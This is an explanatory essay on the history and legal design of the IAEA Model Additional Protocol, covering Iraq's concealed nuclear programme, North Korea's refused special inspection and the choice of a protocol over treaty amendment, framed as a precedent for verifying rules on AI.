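# The IAEA Model Additional Protocol: wider inspection powers without treaty amendment, and whether AI verification could follow the same route

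## What could IAEA inspectors do before 1991, and how did Iraq's programme escape them?

The Model Additional Protocol is a standard agreement on nuclear inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved in May 1997. A state that signs its own version, called an additional protocol, tells the agency's inspectors more about its nuclear activities and lets them visit more places at short notice. The agency introduced it without amending any treaty, and it binds only the states that accept it. The same approach could in principle let an existing international body check rules on artificial intelligence. The agency created the protocol because in 1991 inspectors found a large nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which they had been visiting twice a year.

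### The agency and its agreements

The IAEA is based in Vienna. Its founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, sets its purposes, organs and functions. Its 35-state Board of Governors approves inspection agreements and judges whether states comply with them. The inspectors work for the Secretariat, the agency's staff, which is led by a Director General. The agency uses the word "safeguards" for the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

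Most of this work rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 5 March 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article III requires every other party to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA accepting safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

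There are three types of safeguards agreement. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. States outside the treaty, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, have item-specific agreements, which follow an older document, INFCIRC/66, and cover only named facilities or material. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but each has a voluntary-offer agreement that opens civilian facilities it chooses. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, traces the American offer to 1967, when Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon members of the European Community objected that it was unfair for a draft treaty to put safeguards on non-nuclear-weapon states alone.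 The United States signed the agreement in November 1977, and it took effect on 9 December 1980.

### How INFCIRC/153 works

All comprehensive agreements under the treaty follow one model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, after its circular number. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated it between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board approved it by consensus that April.

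The document's opening paragraphs are broad. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all of it. The agency's mandate is therefore to check both that the state's declaration is accurate (correctness) and that it leaves nothing out (completeness). The procedures in the second half of the document are much narrower, and nearly all of them are for checking correctness.

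The core method is bookkeeping. A state divides its facilities into "material balance areas", records every batch of uranium, plutonium or thorium that enters or leaves each one, and reports the changes to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They then add what came in to the opening stock and subtract what went out and what is on hand at the end. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". A small remainder is normal, since powders stick to pipes and scales are imprecise. Iraq, for example, had openly imported 4,514 kg of natural uranium from Italy in 1979. Inspectors later located 4,323 kg, and the missing 191 kg was less than the losses and measured waste Iraq had already declared.

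The method works well for declared material, but the trouble lay with everything that was not declared. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from two US national laboratories, found no significant diversion of declared material under such an agreement.

Access was the tightest limit. On a routine inspection, inspectors could see only the accounting records and "strategic points", places inside a declared facility that the state and the agency had agreed on in advance. They had no routine right to enter other rooms in the facility or other buildings nearby. They normally gave a week's notice, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants. INFCIRC/153 also limited routine inspections to at most 50 inspector-days a year at a reactor and one visit a year at a site with very little nuclear material.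 The state could reject individual inspectors, and the agency could ask for only the "minimum amount of information" that its task required.

Much of the nuclear industry fell outside the reporting system. Safeguards did not apply to mining or ore processing. The full procedures began only when uranium was pure enough to go into fuel or an enrichment plant, although a state had to report imports and exports of cruder material. A state could also have modest stocks exempted on request, including up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. States did not have to report factories that made centrifuges or other specialised equipment, trade in such equipment, or research that used no nuclear material.

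Then there was the matter of timing. INFCIRC/153 calls for design information on a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and leaves the exact deadline to a side document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. Until 1992 the standard deadline in that document was 180 days before the first material went in. The state alone chose the date from which those 180 days counted back. It could therefore pour the concrete, install the machines and finish the plant without telling anyone, and still be in compliance so long as the building held no uranium. (In compliance with the safeguards agreement, that is. The treaty separately forbids these states to make nuclear weapons, whatever stage a plant has reached.)

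INFCIRC/153 contained one way past these limits. If the agency judged its information inadequate, it could seek a special inspection with access to other places, and in an urgent case the Board could demand that the state comply. But the agency had to consult the state first and ordinarily needed its agreement, and officials came to see requesting a special inspection as confrontational.

### What Iraq did

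Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. The agency's knowledge of its nuclear work came from twice-yearly inspections at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, which covered two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), a safeguards official who led one of the later missions, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

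In the rest, Iraq converted uranium into metal and into the compounds that enrichment requires, built and ran enrichment equipment, and worked on a neutron initiator, the component that starts a bomb's chain reaction. Iraq also hid some of the work inside the inspected facilities. It irradiated undeclared uranium in the IRT-5000, a reactor under safeguards, and in three campaigns separated about five grams of plutonium from that uranium in a laboratory on the site. This was practice, since a bomb takes several kilograms. It also did small-scale research for the secret programme with uranium that had been lawfully exempted from safeguards.

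Iraq spent most of the money on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, and a weapon needs far more. Iraq tried five methods and preferred electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter atoms land in a separate collector. The United States had used the process in the Second World War and then dropped it. When the Gulf War began, eight large separators were in limited operation at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and a twin plant was under construction at Ash Sharqat. According to Iraq's own figures, reproduced in the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, the process had produced 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 per cent at Tuwaitha and 685 grams at 3 per cent at Al Tarmiya, far short of what a weapon needs. *An Overview of the IAEA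 Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, who led the inspection effort one after the other, estimates that the two finished plants would have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb.

The other routes were less advanced. Work on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, began in 1982. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that Iraq abandoned it in 1987 or 1988 for gas centrifuges, which it developed with help from experts associated with West German firms. The centrifuge group got a single carbon-fibre machine to run. At the performance Dillon and Baute report, a hundred such machines would have needed about a year to produce one kilogram of weapon-usable uranium. Iraq intended chemical enrichment to supply the electromagnetic plants with better feed, and a laser project started in 1981 was unsuccessful.

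All this needed uranium, and the agency's consolidated report to the Security Council, which the United Nations (1997) published, traces where it came from.

| Source of uranium | Received or produced | Quantity | Did Iraq report it to the IAEA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | June 1980 and May–June 1982 | 286,446 kg of ore concentrate | Yes |
| Niger, first consignment | 8 February 1981 | 137,435 kg of ore concentrate | Yes |
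| Niger, second consignment | 18 March 1982 | 139,409 kg of ore concentrate | No |
| Brazil | 1981–1982 | 24,260 kg of uranium dioxide | No, not until July 1991 |
| Al Qaim fertiliser plant, Iraq | Six years of operation, to 1990 | 168 tonnes of ore concentrate | No, and it had no duty to |

Accounts differ on whether Iraq declared its uranium purchases from Niger. Rosenthal and colleagues say Iraq properly declared them, but Thorne counts Portuguese and Nigerien material among nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that Iraq had never reported. The United Nations report is more reliable because it gives the dates of Iraq's letters and the number of barrels. It also explains why no exporter exposed the omissions. Neither Niger nor Brazil was then in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither had to tell the agency about its sales.

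Iraq also imported high-voltage power supplies for the separators, centrifuge components, about 100 tonnes of a special high-strength steel, and plans and machinery for a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira in the north. Exporters had a plausible reason not to report these sales. As a treaty member, Iraq had promised to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, so presumably it would use the goods only in plants that inspectors visited.

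Much of this violated Iraq's safeguards agreement: the plutonium, the Brazilian oxide, the second Nigerien consignment, and the use of undeclared uranium at Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya. But Iraq had no duty to report Al Qaim's concentrate, or the workshops that machined magnets and spun rotors. It also had no firm obligation to report Ash Sharqat, the centrifuge factory at Al Furat or the weapons centre at Al Atheer, because although all three were well under construction, none had come within 180 days of receiving nuclear material.

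After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq drew up a crash programme to build a first bomb from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors, which contained almost 50 kg of highly enriched uranium from Russia and France. Inspectors checked that fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990 and found all of it present. By January 1991 Iraq was in a position to start extracting the uranium, and because inspections were six months apart, it could have expected several months before the next one. The war stopped the plan, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995.

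### How inspectors uncovered the programme

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. It gave Iraq 15 days to declare everything it owned that could be used for a nuclear weapon. It also required immediate IAEA inspections, including at undeclared sites designated by a new UN Special Commission. These powers were imposed on a defeated country and did not come from its safeguards agreement. Dillon and Baute describe the access rights that followed as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

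Iraq first declared, on 18 April, that it had no weapon-usable material, though the agency had counted its reactor fuel five months earlier. A second declaration on 27 April listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the Al Qaim plant but none of the enrichment or weapons sites. The first team of 35 left Vienna on 14 May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. The reactor fuel was safe. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel during the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed inspectors where. The inspectors learned less from the suspect buildings, because Iraq had stripped them of equipment and in places had wrecked them further after the air raids. At Al Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply far too large for one.

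The breakthrough came from outside the agency, when reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha soon after the team left. Veterans of the American wartime programme studied the team's pictures of Al Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for electromagnetic separation. In late June, a second team tried to find them. Guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp unannounced. While guards held them at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. On 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by several methods but still insisted that the purpose was peaceful.

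Iraq maintained that claim until the autumn. In September the sixth team, acting on intelligence from member states, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the programme's files. Iraqi officials seized one cache, kept it for about six hours and removed papers on weapon design before returning it, but some inspectors had hidden documents in their clothing. One of these was a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the site where Iraq planned to develop and build its bombs. Iraqi forces then held the team in a car park from 24 to 28 September. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged research on weapons, and a week later it admitted Al Atheer's purpose.

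Even so, Iraq disclosed the crash programme and the true headquarters of its centrifuge work, at Rashdiya on the edge of Baghdad, only after Hussein Kamel, the minister who ran the weapons effort, left the country in August 1995. By then, inspectors had spent four years in Iraq with almost unlimited rights of access. The 1997 report to the Security Council accepts that some uncertainty is unavoidable when inspectors search a whole country for things that are easy to hide, and treats how much to tolerate as a political judgement.

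### Faults in the text and faults in practice

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the IAEA's failure to catch Iraq's cheating both to the limits INFCIRC/153 placed on the agency and to steps the agency could have taken but did not.

Some gaps were in the text itself. Inspectors on routine visits had no right to go beyond the strategic points, and the agency received no reports on Al Qaim's output, the rotor workshops or the imported power supplies. Other failures came from the agency's habits. It had a continuing right to check that a plant still matched its declared design, but rarely went back to do so. INFCIRC/153 allowed any objective method that was technically feasible, yet inspectors did not wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work until they reached Iraq in 1991. The Secretariat did not systematically read open sources and was wary of information from governments. It seems to have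 assumed that if a state cheated, some intelligence service would notice and pass on the location. No service did so, even in the year before the war, when several governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's centrifuges.

The 180-day deadline was a matter of practice rather than a fault in the rules. Under INFCIRC/153, states were to provide information as early as possible, and the deadline was in a side document that the agency and a state could change without amending their agreement.

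A bolder agency might have caught Iraq at Tuwaitha. Surface samples are good at revealing undeclared work close to where inspectors take them, and some of Iraq's was only a few buildings away. It is less clear that the agency could have exposed Al Tarmiya. At least one government had suspected the site before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted on a tip, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence. The agency's habits and the text it worked under also reinforced each other. Under that text, inspectors had to keep their requests and visits to the minimum, which gave them little encouragement to look for what a state had left out.

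The Board could correct much of the faulty practice under its existing authority, and in 1992 it changed the rule on design information so that states would report new plants much earlier. Wider access and reports on mines or equipment makers went beyond that authority, and under paragraph 23 of INFCIRC/153 the agency could amend a safeguards agreement only if the state concerned agreed.

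## Why was a new protocol chosen instead of an amendment?

The rules that kept inspectors away from undeclared nuclear work were in the agreements between the IAEA and individual states. The Statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore stay as they were, but each state had to consent before its own obligations grew. The Board took about five years to settle on this approach. It began with measures that existing agreements already allowed, and did not seriously debate how to obtain authority for the rest until 1995.

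### What the Board did with the powers it had

Hans Blix, the Director General, told a US Senate committee in 1991 that the inspection system needed "sharper teeth". He wanted more information, including export data, access to suspicious places, and easier recourse to the Security Council. Rosenthal and colleagues use records of the Board's meetings to trace what happened to these requests. In November 1991 the Secretariat made its first two proposals, on special inspections and design information, and kept both within the terms of INFCIRC/153.

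The Secretariat wanted the Board to confirm that special inspections could take place at undeclared sites as well as declared ones. On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections and to seek access to additional information and locations, but added that such inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". The Board may have meant that few states would cheat, or that inspectors should use the power only as a last resort. It also avoided the subject of intelligence. Blix had planned to invite governments to share their own intelligence and to set up a small unit to assess it. The Board did not adopt Belgium's proposed wording on this, and Germany could only record its view that the Director General might use information from any source.

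The proposal on design information met more resistance because it would make more work for honest states. The Secretariat asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Germany doubted that anyone could say at that stage which details mattered. India thought such early information trivial and expensive to collect, and Bulgaria pointed out that foreign designers might have to agree to its release. Argentina and Brazil suggested reporting in stages, and in February 1992 the Board accepted a staged version. A state would now tell the agency when it decided to build, then send a questionnaire based on preliminary plans at least 180 days before construction began. It would send another on the finished plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

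On paper, this closed the gap that had let Iraq build whole plants without reporting them. But the Board could not write the new deadlines into any state's Subsidiary Arrangements, the side documents that contained the old deadline. It called on states to supply the information and asked them to adapt those documents together with the Secretariat. The measure therefore needed no new treaty but still depended on each state's cooperation.

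The third effort, on trade and production, shrank over time. In January 1992 the Secretariat proposed that states with comprehensive agreements report all their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment. Inspectors would then check that imported equipment had arrived at the declared plant and stayed there. The Secretariat recognised that this went beyond existing authority. It suggested that states start voluntarily and asked the Board to request a draft protocol. The Board approved one more than five years later.

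Few governments were ready for that. Japan objected that the equipment proposals went beyond INFCIRC/153 and would require significant changes in national law, and Canada worried about the cost and value of the checks. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, disliked the list of equipment, which came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries to which they did not belong. After several rewrites, the Board accepted a voluntary scheme in February 1993, under which states would report exports and imports of nuclear material and exports of listed equipment. The scheme gave inspectors no new access, and the Board had to approve any change to the list used in it. France had argued a year earlier that reports on the trade, production and stocks of uranium ore concentrate might have prevented what happened in Iraq. The scheme did not cover production, so a plant like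 Al Qaim could still have operated without anyone reporting its output.

Environmental sampling, which inspectors had first used in Iraq, was easier to fit into the existing rules because it counted as one of the objective methods that INFCIRC/153 allowed. Inspectors wipe surfaces, and a laboratory checks the wipes for microscopic traces of material processed nearby. The Secretariat tested the method in field trials in 12 countries, and in 1995 the Board took note of Blix's intention to use it wherever inspectors already had access. Sampling let inspectors learn more from the places they could already enter, but it did not give them access to new ones.

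### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The Board had reaffirmed special inspections in February 1992, and within about a year it had to use them. North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. In its first declaration, the government listed a reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory" at Yongbyon. The laboratory was actually a large plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. The government told inspectors that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single run, using a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Samples of the plutonium, and wipes from the sealed glove boxes where staff handled it, indicated that there had been several runs.

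The United States suspected that North Korea had removed up to a full core of fuel from the reactor in 1989. It gave the agency satellite photographs of two undeclared structures near the plant, which appeared to be radioactive waste stores that someone had tried to disguise. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the Board's members were "stunned to silence" when the Secretariat showed them the pictures. The Board now accepted in practice that the agency could act on a government's intelligence, a principle it had declined to put in writing a year earlier.

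Analyzing the waste would have helped show how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military. Blix then formally requested a special inspection. The agency had carried out only one before, in Romania, at the invitation of a government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done. North Korea refused again, and Blix took the matter to the Board.

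Paragraph 18 of the agreement allows the Board to demand action without delay if it judges this "essential and urgent". The Board applied the same words to access and information in Iran in June 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2026). In 1993 the Board used paragraph 18 for the first time to demand a special inspection, and gave North Korea three months to allow it. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply, but it did not. North Korea left the IAEA itself in June 1994. Negotiations with the United States then produced the Agreed Framework, which froze the Yongbyon plants under the agency's supervision.

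Rosenthal and colleagues count this as a success for the inspectors, who detected, investigated and reported the breach using only their powers under INFCIRC/153. That is a fair judgment of the detection, although it helped that the suspicious buildings stood next to declared ones. The agency still could not get inside them. Wider legal powers would probably not have secured access either, because a government prepared to defy the Security Council could have defied a protocol too.

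The case showed why inspectors needed a way to follow up smaller doubts without starting a crisis. Blix had laboratory results and satellite photographs before he asked for a special inspection, and by then the request amounted to an accusation. In April 1993 the agency's outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, recommended new arrangements for investigating possible undeclared sites, to work alongside special inspections. They modelled these on the new Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspection rules governments had just agreed by consensus.

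### Programme 93+2 divides the measures in two

The advisory group also recommended wider use of environmental sampling and published information, and raised the possibility of cutting some routine inspections in exchange. Several governments were uneasy. Germany did not want the agency to look like an "international police force", and India spoke of "police on the prowl". Germany also told the Board in June 1993 that most of the group's ideas probably went beyond INFCIRC/153 and would require further agreements between the agency and each state concerned. The United States favoured the ideas but drew the same legal conclusion, and called for new protocols to the existing agreements.

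In November 1993 the Secretariat set up a programme to work out what the recommendations would cost, whether the techniques worked and what legal authority they needed. It was called Programme 93+2 because it was to deliver proposals within two years. When the Board discussed the plan in December, its chairman recorded that new measures had to accord with existing agreements, or states had to agree to them freely, and this condition governed the work that followed.

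Most of the programme's legal work involved applying that condition to each measure in turn. The Secretariat gave the Board a first analysis in February 1995. In May it sorted its proposals into Part 1 measures, which it could carry out under its existing authority, and Part 2 measures, which needed new consent. A table attached to GOV/2863, the Secretariat's final proposal of May 1996, gives the legal basis for each measure, and Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce the table. Three examples from each group follow.

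| Measure | Group | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Early design information on new plants | Part 1 | INFCIRC/153 already requires design information (paragraphs 42, 45 and 49) |
| Environmental sampling at strategic points | Part 1 | INFCIRC/153 permits surveillance and other objective methods (paragraph 74) |
| Routine inspections without notice at strategic points | Part 1 | INFCIRC/153 provides for them (paragraph 84) |
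| Reports on the location and output of uranium and thorium mines | Part 2 | New consent needed |
| Reports on factories that make specified nuclear equipment | Part 2 | New consent needed |
| Visits to declared research sites that hold no nuclear material | Part 2 | New consent needed |

The new consent mostly concerned places and activities with no nuclear material, or with uranium not refined enough for the full procedures to apply. *Additional Protocol*, the IAEA's introduction to the subject, describes the Part 2 measures as covering the whole fuel cycle "from mines to nuclear waste". It lists satellite imagery under Part 1, which makes sense because the agency can use it without a state granting access to any site.

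The boundary was less clear in a few places. The Secretariat thought INFCIRC/153 sometimes entitled it to descriptions of the other buildings on a nuclear site, depending on the plant's layout. It listed access to any place on a site under both headings. Inspectors had lacked this access at Tuwaitha, so its classification mattered, and a state could reasonably dispute the Secretariat's reading.

In June 1995 the Board took note of Blix's plan to start on Part 1 and urged states to cooperate, but Part 2 still needed a legal basis.

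### Why the Statute and the treaty stayed as they were

A great advantage of amending the Statute is that an amendment binds every member, including those that opposed it. Under Article XVIII, the General Conference, in which all members sit, must first consider the Board's observations and approve the amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. It then comes into force for all members, although a member unwilling to accept it may leave the agency.

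Members have completed this procedure three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989. According to the IAEA, all three amendments concerned Article VI, which determines who sits on the Board. The General Conference approved two more on 1 October 1999, but neither is in force. One would replace annual budgets with two-year budgets. The other would change the Board's composition again and enlarge it from 35 members to 43, according to an IAEA (2025) leaflet that encourages states to accept the amendment.

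The enlargement shows how slow this route can be. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances by 12 June 2025, when the amendment needed 120. The Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, for a total of 70. But the threshold rises as membership grows. The agency has had 182 members since Timor-Leste joined in September 2026, so the amendment now needs 122 acceptances and, on these figures, is still 52 short. The United States, Russia and China have not accepted it.

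Nobody could have known this in 1995, so the fate of the enlargement did not cause the choice of a protocol. As Rosenthal and colleagues reconstruct the legal debate, changing the Statute was not one of the alternatives.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder still to amend. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA Board. A majority that includes those same states must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it. Each state could therefore have stayed out of an amendment, just as it could stay out of a protocol, but a single nuclear-weapon state could have blocked the amendment for all of them.

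The decisive reason was that neither the Statute nor the treaty contained the limits on inspectors. The Statute already allowed the agency to apply safeguards that a state accepted by agreement, and the treaty's requirement was already broad enough. The limits came from INFCIRC/153 and the agreements modelled on it, which restricted inspectors to strategic points and left out mines and equipment makers. Even if members had widened the agency's functions in the Statute, an inspector at Tuwaitha would still have had a right to see only the places named under Iraq's safeguards agreement.

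A more radical amendment might have placed inspection duties directly on every member of the agency. That would have avoided the need for separate consent, but it would also have extended those duties to India, Israel and Pakistan, which were IAEA members but not parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan had objected at nearly every stage to any suggestion that the new measures might apply to them. Such an amendment probably could not have gained the necessary support.

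The remaining texts to amend were the safeguards agreements themselves. Rewriting the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, would not have changed the agreements already in force, since each was a separate treaty between the agency and a state or group of states. The agency would have had to negotiate the change with every party. The same is true of adding a protocol, so its advantage over an amendment is mainly practical, in that it leaves the old text alone. INFCIRC/153 was a set of compromises between governments that wanted strict inspections and others that wanted light ones. Reopening the text would have invited both sides to renegotiate all of those compromises.

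### Could the Board simply reinterpret the agreements?

A quicker option was to rely on the existing agreements, and in its report of February 1995 the Secretariat set out two ways to read them. On one reading, the agency had a duty to verify that a state had declared everything, so the agreements had to be read as giving it the means to do so. On the other, this duty did not itself give the agency any powers, and authority for any specific measure had to be explicit.

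Spain argued for a broad reading of INFCIRC/153 when the Board met in March 1995. It relied on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which states interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms and in light of its object and purpose. The purpose of INFCIRC/153 was to prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Spain saw nothing in Blix's proposals that openly contradicted the document, so it asked whether the Board could put them into practice without amending it. If members agreed, the Board or the General Conference could issue an interpretative declaration.

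A declaration could have applied at once to every state with a comprehensive agreement, without new signatures or parliamentary approval. The broad opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 also support Spain's argument, but the detailed provisions, which states had deliberately made narrow, count against it. If the agency's general duty entitled inspectors to go wherever that duty required, those limits would have had no effect, and treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the terms as well as their purpose.

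Most governments that spoke on the legal question wanted explicit consent. Egypt preferred a restrictive reading of the agreements. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77, said several of the measures required additional authority. France, on behalf of the European Union, called for an "additional, explicit and voluntary commitment" from each state. Spain's position was therefore at odds with the EU's.

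The Secretariat advised caution about a declaration that would have increased its own powers. It told Board members that they could interpret the Statute and INFCIRC/153 liberally, but that the Secretariat should not find more authority in the agreements than they clearly implied. Safeguards agreements were bilateral, so the agency could not be their only interpreter. A state that rejected the Board's reading could have turned inspectors away while claiming to keep its agreement, and the dispute would have shifted to the agreement's meaning instead of what the state was hiding.

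The Secretariat also considered relying on states to grant extra access voluntarily. A state could already let inspectors do more than its agreement required, and South Africa had shown how well this could work. After joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, it let inspectors visit any location they thought necessary and take environmental samples. The inspectors asked about a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, concealed under a concrete pad, and about an abandoned nuclear facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba site. Their questions contributed to the government's decision to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The government then let the agency interview people who had worked on the programme.

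South Africa had decided to give up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, so it gave inspectors wider access than any agreement did. Such permission is least dependable when a government starts to hide something, because the government then has a strong reason to end the access. The Secretariat told the Board that it needed "something more stable than voluntary permission, which States could withdraw", and that this required a further legal instrument with each state.

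That month the Board endorsed the general direction of Programme 93+2 but left open both the specific measures and their legal basis. It did interpret the agreements on one important question, declaring that safeguards should be designed to verify that states' declarations were correct and complete, so as to give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear activities existed. Spain's approach thus prevailed on the purpose of inspections, but the agency would have to ask each state for the new powers needed to carry them out.

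### One protocol for every state

Two months later, in May 1995, the Secretariat was still flexible about form. It suggested that each state choose the instrument that suited its own law, such as a protocol, an exchange of letters or a longer set of Subsidiary Arrangements. The United States supported this, provided that the contents were binding and the same for every state. It also saw new instruments of any kind as a way to avoid having to settle the exact limits of the agency's existing powers.

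The European Union asked for identical terms for all the states concerned, in instruments with the same legal authority as the safeguards agreements. A letter or a technical side document might have been quicker, but could have left the agency with dozens of slightly different commitments and a dispute over how binding each was. The preference for a single text gradually prevailed. The Secretariat circulated a first draft of a protocol in November 1995 and submitted a formal draft in May 1996. That June, after twelve hours of debate over two days, the Board set up a committee to negotiate the final version.

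Rosenthal and colleagues are struck by how little members argued over whether the agency already had the authority for the new measures, although the question was basic to the effort. Some members were convinced that it lacked the authority, and others were willing to assume so. A debate over which measures were already lawful could have been long and bitter, and might have ended without an answer. Putting both the legally doubtful measures and the clearly new ones in a protocol made that debate unnecessary.

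The negotiators still had to decide how the new text would fit with the old. One draft would have sorted the provisions of INFCIRC/153 into four lists, according to whether each applied to the protocol, applied with additions, gave way to it or had no bearing on it. There were 116 paragraphs to classify, and the United States asked for something more flexible. Under the final Article 1, which is two sentences long, the provisions of the safeguards agreement apply to the protocol so far as they are relevant and compatible, and the protocol prevails where the two conflict.

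This is why the protocol depends so heavily on the safeguards agreement. It has no general amendment procedure and no clause on how long it lasts, because the Secretariat expected the safeguards agreement to cover both. A state cannot conclude a protocol without a safeguards agreement. If a state declines the protocol, its existing agreement stays unchanged and the agency continues to inspect under the older rules.

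Creating a separate protocol made it harder for the agency to claim wider powers under existing agreements. Before 1997, it could argue that a generous reading of a comprehensive agreement entitled it to some of the contested measures. Once the Board had approved a separate instrument to grant them, a state that had not signed could reply that it had no obligation to accept them. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that some of the Board's decisions support the generous reading, but they conclude that the protocol's existence undercuts it "politically, if not also legally". The agency would need every state to join to have the same powers everywhere.

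A protocol amends no other treaty, but it is a treaty in its own right, so each state must join it formally. According to a 2002 IAEA booklet, the state tells the agency that it wants a protocol, the Board approves the text, and the two sides sign. The protocol can take effect on signature if the state's own law allows it. Otherwise it takes effect once the state confirms that it has met its domestic requirements, which in many countries include a vote in parliament. The Board therefore accepted a long series of national ratifications in place of a collective one.

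Protocols were slow to take effect. According to the booklet, 64 states had signed one by 10 September 2002, a little over five years after the Board approved the model, but only 27 had brought one into force or were applying it provisionally while ratification was pending. Each of those 27 had nonetheless given inspectors wider powers without waiting for any other state. The amendment to enlarge the Board had more acceptances after a similar period, 41 by the end of 2004, but had still not taken effect.

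## What must a state declare and open under the protocol?

The Model Additional Protocol's 18 articles and two annexes require a state to report on much more of its nuclear industry and to let inspectors visit more places when they have a permitted reason. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), a report to the General Conference, reprints the text with the Board's decisions of 15 May 1997. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every measure in the model. Nuclear-weapon states and states with item-specific agreements may choose which measures to accept.

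Under Article 1, the protocol overrides the safeguards agreement only where the two conflict, so routine inspections continue as before. The new visits, called "complementary access", have their own rules. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the protocol does not call these visits "inspections", partly because none of the protocol's articles apply to inspections under the older agreement.

### What a state declares

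Article 2 lists the information a state must provide, and Article 3 sets the deadlines. Most of the first declaration is due within 180 days after the protocol takes effect. The state then sends an update by 15 May each year, even if nothing has changed.

| Subject | What the state reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Research without nuclear material | Location and general description of government-backed work on the fuel cycle | 180 days, then yearly |
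| Nuclear sites | Use of every building, its contents if these are not obvious, and a map | 180 days, then yearly |
| Manufacture of listed equipment | Scale of operations at each location | 180 days, then yearly |
| Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | Location, status, capacity and total national output | 180 days, then yearly |
| Stocks of unrefined uranium and thorium | Amount, composition and use wherever a location has over 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 of thorium | 180 days, then yearly |
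| Material exempted from safeguards | Quantities, uses and, in most cases, locations | 180 days, then yearly |
| Waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, no longer under safeguards | Plans to process it further | 180 days before processing |
| Exports of listed equipment | Item, quantity, destination and date | Within 60 days after each quarter |
| Future plans | Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | 180 days, then yearly |

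A state must report research "carried out anywhere" that its government funds, authorises or controls, including projects abroad. This duty covers the development of enrichment, reactors, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and a few related processes, but not basic science or medical and agricultural uses. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain wastes. A company designing a new reactor with its own money could therefore stay out of the declaration if it used no nuclear material and the government had not specifically authorised the work.

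Annex I lists 15 manufacturing activities, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling electromagnetic separators, producing nuclear-grade graphite and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control. The state describes the scale of each operation but does not account for every item. For mines, the state gives the agency one production figure for the whole country. The agency can ask for the output of a single mine, but the detailed bookkeeping required for refined uranium does not apply.

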